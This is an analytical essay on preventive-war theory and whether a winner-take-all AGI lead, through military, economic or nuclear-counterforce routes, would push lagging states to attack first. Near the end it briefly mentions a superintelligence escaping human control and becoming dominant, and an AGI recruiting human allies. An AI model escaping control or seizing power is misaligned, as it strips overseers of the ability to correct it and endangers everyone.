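# Whether expecting a winner-take-all AI lead makes states likelier to attack first

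## Why a state might attack a rival that is getting stronger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Several American companies say they are trying to build it, and some organisations in other countries share the aim. Some people think the first state to have AGI would gain a permanent advantage over every other state, but others dispute this. Governments have to decide what to do before anyone knows who is right. A government that expects to lose the race, and expects the loss to be permanent, has a reason to consider stopping its rival by force while it still can.

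Political scientists have for decades studied preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival because that rival is getting stronger. Their evidence comes from armies, economies and territory, so applying it to AI requires care, but the logic is general and the vocabulary is useful.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems build better AI systems, and it is one common reason for thinking that a small lead could grow into an enormous one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state that could dictate terms for three years before its rivals caught up would have a large lead but not a decisive strategic advantage. The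 winner-take-all belief is that the first state to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The leading state is the one ahead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and the lagging state is a rival that is behind and fears the consequences.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack is the use of force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes its rival is about to strike. Stephen Van Evera's lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War* class Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as preemptive and the 2003 American attack on Iraq as preventive. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. For example, the forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state develops superintelligence, but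 a war to stop that development would be preventive in the usual sense.

Preemptive and preventive attacks have different causes. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. If striking first improves the odds of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful agreement will hold without an outside enforcer. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason in quite this way, because they have usually lived for years beside the same rival, with the same weapons, without attacking. Preventive motives seem to him more common and more important, and he cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

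A state that is behind in a race for AGI has mostly preventive reasons to attack. Its leaders have such a reason if they dislike the conditions they expect to live under later, even if they don't expect to be attacked soon.

### Why the stronger state's promises fail

War destroys things, so it is puzzling that states don't simply agree on a settlement instead. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each, state A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The expected value of war is then 50 for A and 30 for B. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting would.

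Fearon gives two explanations for war that hold even when leaders are rational. The first is that states hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve to win a better bargain, so they misjudge what the other side will accept. The second is the commitment problem, which arises because a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future power. Both sides may see a good bargain and still be unable to rely on it, because no court or police force can enforce it.

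His model of the commitment problem runs over many rounds. In each round the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability, p₂, from the next round onward. Once it is stronger it will demand all that its new strength can extract, and both states know this in advance. The most it can do to keep the peace today is to give its rival everything at stake in the present round. Even that is too little when

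δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the declining state's cost of war and δ is the discount factor, the weight that a state puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. In words, attack is rational if the expected loss of power is large enough relative to the cost of fighting.

This result holds even when the two states agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, understand each other's motives, and want to avoid the costs of war. The declining state may not expect an invasion. In Fearon's phrase, it "fears the peace it will have to accept". His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had taken Saudi Arabia as well, it would not have gone on to invade the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. He also cites Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the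 Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there. Fearon thinks such fears more often make a government more willing to run risks in a crisis that has other causes than start a war on their own.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) generalized the argument by showing that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. Preemption fits the same pattern, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power.

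Powell's rule for preventive war is simpler when states are patient. The declining state fights if the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive a war, exceeds the share that the war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough, because it would have to exceed 100 percentage points.

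The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make concessions along the way to keep its rival from attacking. It cannot do this if most of the shift happens at once, as it would in an intelligence explosion. In Powell's model, the loser ends up with nothing, which is the worst outcome the model allows. Patell and Guest consider a worse one, which they call trampling, where a state uses a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival.

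### Windows

Van Evera describes the same situation as a window, a period when acting now seems better than acting later. A lagging state might see a window of opportunity about to close, as its chance of stopping the rival shrinks, and at the same time a window of vulnerability about to open, as its own exposure grows.

Van Evera lists several ways windows make declining states more dangerous. War now looks better than war later, so leaders either start a war or bargain more recklessly because they mind the risk less. The rising state's promises lose their value. Diplomacy is also hurried, which leaves little time to negotiate or give warnings, so each side learns less about what the other will fight for.

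The size of a window depends partly on how easy conquest is. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) gives the example of two states whose balance of forces swings from 2 to 1 in one side's favour to 2 to 1 against it. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, the swing matters little, because neither state can conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's strength, the declining state could conquer its rival before the swing and be conquered after it. Strong defences thus remove much of the motive for preventive war, since a state has less to fear from decline if it can still protect itself afterwards. Van Evera adds that a false belief in easy conquest has the same effects as a true one, because states act on what they believe.

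He concludes that windows in general are "common in perception, rare in reality". That is one scholar's summary of a long and contested history, but it bears directly on AI, where the expected power shift has not happened and nobody can measure it.

### A condition for attack

A single inequality can show which beliefs matter most. It is a simplification of the models above and appears in neither Fearon nor Powell in this form. Imagine the lagging state's leaders comparing two futures year by year, with these quantities in mind:

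- s is the value per year of the present situation.
- w is the average value per year after fighting now, with the chance of failure already counted in.
- d is the value per year of life under a dominant rival.
- b is their belief, between 0 and 1, that domination is coming.
- T is the number of years that domination would last.
- δ is the yearly discount factor.

If they fight, they expect w in every year from now on. If they wait, they enjoy s this year. From next year, with probability b, they drop to d for T years and then return to s. Adding up both streams with discounting, and cancelling what they share, makes attack look better when

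s − w < δ · b · (1 − δ^T) · (s − d)

The left side is how much worse a year of war would be for the state than a year like today. The right side is how much worse a year of domination would be, scaled down because domination might never come and might last only a limited time.

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that s = 50, w = 30, d = 5 and δ = 0.95. War then lowers the state's yearly payoff by 20, and domination lowers it by 45. If domination is permanent, the term in T disappears and attacking is the better choice once b exceeds 20 ÷ (0.95 × 45), or about 0.47. A government would therefore have reason to attack even if it thought domination slightly less likely than not.

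| Case | w | d | T | Attack pays if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War without nuclear retaliation | 30 | 5 | permanent | 0.47 |
| The same | 30 | 5 | 20 years | 0.73 |
| The same | 30 | 5 | 10 years | never |
| The same | 30 | 5 | 2 years | never |
| War with nuclear retaliation | −200 | 5 | permanent | never |
| The same, with defeat valued like national destruction | −200 | −500 | permanent | 0.48 |
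| The same | −200 | −500 | 10 years | never |

If domination would last only ten years, attacking is never worthwhile, even for leaders who are certain they will be dominated. At this discount rate, ten years of domination carry only about 40 percent of the weight of permanent domination, and two years about 10 percent. For a government certain of being dominated, the break-even point is between 12 and 13 years. How fast a lagging state could catch up, perhaps as a fast follower copying the leader, is therefore a central factual question.

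Nuclear weapons change the left side. A leading state with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after absorbing a first strike, might devastate an attacker in return. If w = −200 represents that outcome, the loss from war rises from 20 to 250 a year. At d = 5, this outweighs the fear of domination, however likely the attacker thinks domination is.

But if the leaders regard permanent defeat as equivalent to the destruction of the nation, and set d = −500, the threshold returns to about 0.48, almost the same as without nuclear weapons. The threshold depends on the ratio between the harm from war and the harm from domination, and both have grown by a similar factor. As a rough rule for the permanent case, attacking at even odds is worthwhile only if domination is a little more than twice as bad as war, with both measured against the present. Leaders who think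 war is at least as bad as domination will never attack on these grounds, however sure they are of losing the race.

The incentive to attack therefore depends mostly on how permanent the rival's lead would be and how bad defeat would be. The probability b also matters, but it cannot exceed 1, while how low d can go depends only on how bad the decision-makers think defeat would be. A government that comes to see defeat as annihilation can convince itself that attacking is worth the risk of nuclear retaliation, even if its forecast of the race has not changed.

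Every term in the inequality is a belief. Patell and Guest note that a rival might doubt whether a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would want to use it to trample others. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so a government that puts 80 percent on each, given the ones before it, gets a b of about 0.51, just over the threshold in the table's top row. At 70 percent each, b is about 0.34, well under the threshold. Patell and Guest add that a rival might expect the advantage to be temporary, which is a belief about T. The value of s also depends on a forecast of how heavy the burden of keeping up will be. In 1953, as Powell recounts, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into war or into some form of dictatorship. If a state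 expects this burden to cut s from 50 to 40, the threshold in the top row falls from 0.47 to 0.30.

This makes the theory hard to test. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a proper test needs a measure of what leaders expected, and that observed shifts in power are a poor substitute.

### Bargains, allies, sabotage and the rival's response

The inequality treats the choice as attack or endure, but real states can also bargain. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength if that prevents an attack. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation", under which a power that took territory was expected to let others take some too, as an example. A rising state can also keep the peace by reducing what its rival would gain from a conflict. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*,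 model a rising state that keeps its own trade barriers so that its rival has less to win from a trade war. Reassurance, meaning steps a leading state takes to try to convince rivals that it will not use its power to destroy or subjugate them, would work by lowering b or raising d.

This argument also leaves out allies. Van Evera argues that defensive alliances make conquest harder, and outside powers may side against whichever state looks more threatening. A lagging state can therefore gain protection after it has fallen behind, or face more enemies if it strikes first.

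The inequality fits limited sabotage badly, and this may be its most important omission. Suppose an operation against a rival's AI programme could end the threat while leaving the attacker at w = 48. Even two years of domination at d = 5 would then justify it once b passed 0.48. But sabotage may only delay the threat, and the attacker might have to repeat it against a rival now on guard. Liu and Wen cite work by Schram in which a declining state uses low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise, and so avoids the full war that the commitment problem would otherwise cause.

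The inequality also treats each state as a single decision-maker that weighs outcomes by their probability. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for its country if victory would help the faction stay in power. Leaders may also judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and gamble when they feel they are below it.

Finally, the rival may hold back to avoid being attacked. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises an argument he made with Alexandre Debs: most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, not from economic growth. If other states can see the investment, the state considering it knows that going ahead would provoke a preventive war, so it holds back. On their account, war requires uncertainty about what the rival is building. Work on AGI is also a deliberate investment, so the same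 threat might deter it. But the argument assumes that the threatened state controls the investment. In the United States, as Patell and Guest point out, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI. A threat against the US government would restrain those companies only if the government was willing and able to restrain them.

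## The case that a lead in AGI would be decisive and permanent

The winner-take-all belief goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might one day control the future. He coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an edge "sufficient to enable" a project "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*).

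Bostrom's definition, unlike the one Patell and Guest use, does not include duration, which he addressed in a second step. As Katja Grace (2014) summarises the argument in *Superintelligence 7*, he first asked whether a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and then whether it would use that advantage to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. If the project held back, its rivals might catch up. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to form a singleton.

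A lead is decisive if at some point the leader could overcome all its rivals, and permanent if nothing later undoes the result. A government considering war has a much weaker case for attacking if the leader's domination would be temporary.

Two later works brought the claim into debates about national security. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have complete dominance over everyone else. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that the leader's advantage would be overwhelming, though they expect rivals to threaten sabotage before anyone gets that far. Both works rely on the same reasoning: once AI automates AI research, a small lead compounds, and the leader converts its AI into power over other states and then locks in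 its position.

### AI that builds better AI

Bostrom treated the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on the subject. Optimization power is the effort and skill going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

If people do all the work of improving an AI, and both their effort and the difficulty stay constant, its capability rises by the same amount each year. Once the AI supplies the effort, in proportion to its own capability, growth becomes exponential. If the difficulty also falls, the growth rate itself keeps rising. But if each improvement makes the next one proportionally harder to find, the two effects cancel and capability goes back to rising by a fixed amount a year. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected the effort, which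 he calls optimization power, to rise and the difficulty, which he calls recalcitrance, probably to fall. He concluded that a takeoff lasting years or less was likely. A summary of the book calls this one of its most controversial arguments and doesn't accept it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a wider feedback loop, in which AI could improve algorithms, the chips that run them and the factories that make the chips, and each success would attract more investment. Rendall and his colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering.

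That observation only partly supports the first link. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go at most twice as fast. If AI did 90 percent, it would go at most ten times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, which faster coding does not supply. AI's share of the work can therefore rise a long way before progress speeds up much. An intelligence explosion also needs more than a single jump in speed, because each generation of AI has to shorten the wait for the next. This is hard for outsiders to check because the companies hold the records of their own research.

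### How a small lead grows

In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a gap is large depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it takes weeks, the leader finishes before anyone else has started, but if it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time.

In between, the leader's advantage depends on the rate of growth. Suppose a follower retraces the leader's path exactly, always six months behind:

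| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |

If a follower stays six months behind the leader, faster growth makes that same delay a much bigger difference in capability. A lead that looks unimportant today could therefore matter enormously during an intelligence explosion. However, if the leader's growth then levels off, the follower catches up six months later. Compounding gives the leader a period of great superiority, which it has to use if the advantage is to last.

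Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capabilities, so there is no threshold that would give supremacy to a state for reaching it a week early. A state with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals' AI development and use the time gained to build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

Other forces could widen the gap. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe that the capabilities of frontier models have tended to improve together. If that continues, whoever reaches one important threshold first will reach many first. The groups that reached earlier thresholds first have also spent the most on computing, although better algorithms have brought rapid gains as well.

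Some people think a lead in AI could be decisive even if takeoff is slow. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues that nobody gained a decisive advantage during the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy. In a slow AI takeoff, a company could hoard its ideas for the few months or years that mattered. The post concedes that a company that hoards its innovations gives up revenue and might fall behind competitors that sell theirs.

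Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's summary, thought that small groups usually lose their technological advantage because the rest of the world is so much bigger. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

This is a good objection to the idea that one laboratory could take over the world, but a much weaker one to the idea that a large state could. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output needs only a threefold gain relative to everyone else to match them all combined. That gain is thousands of times smaller than the one a laboratory would need. The country would still have to mobilise its whole economy to achieve it, and a laboratory's breakthrough doesn't do that by itself.

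### Turning capability into military power

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was, by his account, 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

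The analogy fits his forecast for a lead of two or three years, which would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress if progress runs at ten times the historical pace. A six-month lead would be worth only five years, so his suggestion that "mere months" could be decisive needs further assumptions. He supposes that a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, and that the first superintelligences, even before anyone had deployed them widely, could disable older militaries.

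The coalition had also built its weapons and trained its troops before the war, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition won completely on the battlefield, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. It might come from a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, or from advanced drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival subject to the leader's will. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. A nuclear-armed state facing subnuclear dominance would be much weaker, but it could still threaten to destroy its rival's cities.

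The most direct route to a strategic monopoly is to find and destroy the nuclear weapons a rival would use to retaliate. Submarines and mobile launchers survive because they are hard to locate. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to find even the quietest of today's submarines, and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces from within. Pruet and colleagues consider a scenario, which they do not predict, in which AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. The last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines would then, before its first deployment, face science fifty years beyond what people now expect by the end of its service life. Detection might improve through superconductors that work at higher temperatures than today's and can sense the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. AI shows promise in the search for such materials, but nobody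 has confirmed a breakthrough.

Missile defence could intercept the missiles that survived a first strike. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile, which would require an industrial boom as well as better technology. He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles. The three or so that got through would have been a catastrophe if they had carried nuclear warheads.

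Cyber operations would probably be the quickest route to a decisive advantage, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. The leading state might shut down an opponent's forces or infrastructure, or confuse its commanders with elaborate deceptions, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "fog of war machine".

The last military route is through weapons nobody has thought of yet. This route cannot be assessed directly, but the general argument for it has some weight. Pruet and colleagues note that quantum algorithms for breaking encryption, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and generative AI all came as surprises. A state able to make many such discoveries in a short time might find one that upsets the military balance.

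All these routes assume that AI would greatly accelerate science and engineering. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Many specialists therefore take the idea seriously, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly armies buy and absorb new equipment. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process". Pruet and colleagues find few measurements of AI's effect on science so far and no sound way to project that effect.

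Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the only state with superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Readers of Grace's summary had already argued over this comparison in 2014. Some pointed out that the Spanish owed much of their victory to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, later replied that an AGI would find human allies too. If so, a leading state would not need to defeat the whole world by itself, because some countries would join the side they expected to win.

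### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, examines whether the leading country's economy could become much larger than all the others combined.

At present, economies grow roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. AGI, together with robots able to do physical work, might change this, because a country could then turn its output directly into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would rise as the economy got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

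Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. Take two countries that start with outputs of 1 and 0.8, and let k be 0.1 per year. The larger economy is 1.25 times the size of the smaller at first, 1.5 times after five years and 3.5 times after nine. Shortly before the tenth year, at 9.9, it is 26 times as large. The equation then gives infinite output, so it can only describe a period before physical limits take hold.

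Forethought estimates that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to dominate in this way. It thinks much faster doubling may be technically possible, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. Pruet and colleagues cite a model from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI trends, in which world productivity doubles in three years. The result assumes AGI would need only 2,500 times the computing used to train the largest models so far.

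If other countries trade freely with each other, they grow as one large economy, so a leader with a quarter of world output would fall behind them if it tried to grow on its own. It would need more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that point. It says Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25 percent to about 70 percent. That works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could start from a stronger position.

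Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, since no country makes everything it needs. In Forethought's example, a sudden end to trade leaves every country with a third of its previous output. But the leader would still have more than half of world output, and if its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also threaten to cut off trade to get terms that let it pull ahead.

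A bloc that outgrows its rivals could also split later. If 51 out of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer that nobody tries to outgrow the others in the first place. Forethought replies that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and that a single country doesn't have this problem because its government can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

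Forethought is most worried by the objection that followers can adopt technologies the leader worked hard to discover, and that the leader's own companies will want to sell those technologies abroad. It tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. If the United States led, its government would have to forbid many sales that would make the country richer.

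The economic route requires no aggression and breaks no international rule, so a promise never to attack would do little to reassure a lagging state.

### What would make the lead last

RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views of how long the economic advantage from an early lead in AGI would last. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, and the only real uncertainty is how fast. In the second, AGI differs from earlier technologies because it could let the leader entrench itself permanently. RAND notes that the debate often relies on competing intuitions.

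People who expect a permanent lead need to explain why rivals would stop catching up. Secrecy alone is unlikely to be enough. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, now a basic method of securing communications, and kept it secret for years, but academic researchers later discovered it independently. Pruet and colleagues use this case to show that a capable enough AI could rediscover a technological secret without stealing anything. A leader that relied on secrecy would therefore gain time, which it would have to use to stop its rivals from developing comparable AI through sabotage, control over chips or coercion.

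A leading country could also take resources in space that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that dominated the solar system would have a far larger economy than any possible on Earth. Forethought is mainly uncertain whether a modest advantage would grow during the expansion, so that a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the resources in space. If it would not, expanding into space might lock in a country's dominance but could not create it.

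The leading state's political system would also have to last. Revolts, coups and disputed successions have weakened dominant states before. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could remove these dangers for a dictator, because robotic soldiers and police would always obey and AI surveillance would detect dissent. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime". This part of the argument applies most clearly to authoritarian states. In a democracy, elections would still change who held power and might change what they wanted to do with it.

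For a lead to be decisive, the leader would also have to keep control of its AI systems. Grace observes that AI systems could become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if many different parties controlled them. A company that sold its AI around the world would cause this without intending to.

A lagging state might lose permanently even if no one dominated it. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that, if the common premises about AGI are right, countries without their own frontier AI may never again be able to compete in world markets and politics. They would keep their governments and borders but have almost no influence.

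Finally, the leading state would have to keep control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become dominant. The leading state would then have gained nothing, but, as Delaney points out, China would be no better off under an uncontrolled AI than under a dominant United States. A lagging state may therefore fear permanent defeat even if it doubts that the leading state could control its AI.

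## The case that a lead would not be decisive

*Situational Awareness* claims that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", a line that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. This is the claim sceptics most dispute. They argue that a state that can still destroy its rival's cities is very hard to dominate, however far behind it falls in AI.

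James Fearon makes the fullest version of the argument in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His earlier model of the commitment problem explains why a declining state might attack, but he doubts that losing a race to AGI would cause that kind of decline, at least for a state with nuclear weapons.

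### What a nuclear arsenal protects

Nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its forces, as armies once had to. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. Today even the United States cannot safely invade it and has not persuaded it to give up its weapons programme, despite having far more warheads, tanks and money.

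He compares older conflicts to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win such an auction if it cares more about the outcome.

This protection covers only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war for, chiefly its territory and its regime. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize less vital territory from a nuclear rival, citing a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help. His argument offers little reassurance to countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

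To escape retaliation altogether, the leading state would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards.

### How few surviving weapons are enough

Patell and Guest point out that a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if the harm it expects from retaliation is below an unacceptable level. They cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that the technical conditions make such an advantage unlikely even if only one state has powerful AI.

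Suppose a state has 600 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them, leaving 30. If the attacker's missile defences stop 90 percent of those, three still arrive on average. The table gives the chance that at least one warhead gets through. Its last row covers a single submarine, which may carry up to 200 warheads, according to Sam Winter-Levy, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence and discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

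| Warheads fired in reply | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% | Defence stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (1% of the arsenal) | 47% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 30 (5% of the arsenal) | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 200 (one submarine) | almost 100% | 87% | 18% |

To be 95 percent sure of stopping all 200, the defence would have to stop about 99.97 percent of them.

These figures assume that the attacker knows how well its defences work, which it would not. Suppose its leaders are 90 percent confident that they can stop 99.9 percent of warheads, but see a 10 percent chance that decoys will let half of them through. Against 30 warheads, they should then expect about 1.5 to get through, with nearly all the expected damage coming from the chance that the decoys work. If they were certain of stopping 99.9 percent, they would expect only 0.03 to get through, about a fiftieth as many.

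In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute over how much damage is unacceptable, which is a political judgement. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of a rival's arsenal achieves little, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long treated the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty. A leader who takes that view might act on a capability that is far from perfect.

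### Why leaders could not trust a disarming strike

An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. If a plan required a thousand steps to work, and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the whole plan would succeed 37 percent of the time. Planners could add backups, but they would need to know in advance which steps were likely to fail.

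The most detailed reply is *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He argues that a surprise attack in peacetime would be much simpler, because most weapons would be in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose locations the attacker already knew. The attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea, and hit everything else before the other side could order a launch. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while he thinks leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and respond.

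His shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), suggests how the attacker might find the submarines. Radar satellites could detect the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, laser satellites could detect the submarines themselves down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Winter-Levy thinks this badly underestimates how hard it is to search the ocean. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks most signals, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

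Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow channels to reach the open ocean. So a second-strike force can become vulnerable for years, even without AI. But Winter-Levy says this advantage was never large enough for the United States to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in a strike. Pimpale thinks the United States came closer, writing that it could briefly have disarmed the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and that a secret government study in 1983 found, under generous assumptions, that a new American missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

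Pimpale's scenario also depends on the target being unprepared. Even without advanced AI, a government that feared such an attack could keep more submarines at sea and more launchers on the road.

**Testing.** A disarming strike happens once, so planners cannot improve it through daily use, as engineers can with an air traffic system. Fearon allows that AGI might improve the simulations, but without real cases to check them against, it would be very hard to tell whether the forecasts were better or badly misleading. Cyberattacks are also hard to test, because an attacker that tried its malware on a rival's real command network might appear to be starting the war. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to risk American cities on a claim that nobody had been able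 to test. The difficulty of testing seems to be the sceptics' best argument, because even a much more intelligent system would need to be tested.

**Decoys.** A defender can build dummy launchers, cover roads with netting, or play recorded submarine noise underwater. Suppose it has 100 real launchers and 900 dummies, and the attacker's AI identifies each one correctly 99 percent of the time. If the attacker strikes only those the AI labels as real, it will leave one real launcher untouched on average. To be sure of hitting every real launcher, it would have to strike all 1,000.

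Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that combining the sensor data needed for a perfect strike may be computationally intractable even for the best possible machine. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Pimpale concedes that defenders can produce tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects the side with better AI to find ways to counter them faster.

If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice, because the information it would need isn't available. A submarine captain could choose a patrol route in the same way, but this would not hide the submarine from a sensor that could already detect it.

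Governments can physically disconnect, or "air-gap," their nuclear command systems from outside networks. For messages they have to send by radio, Fearon suggests combining encryption with random code tables on paper. Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

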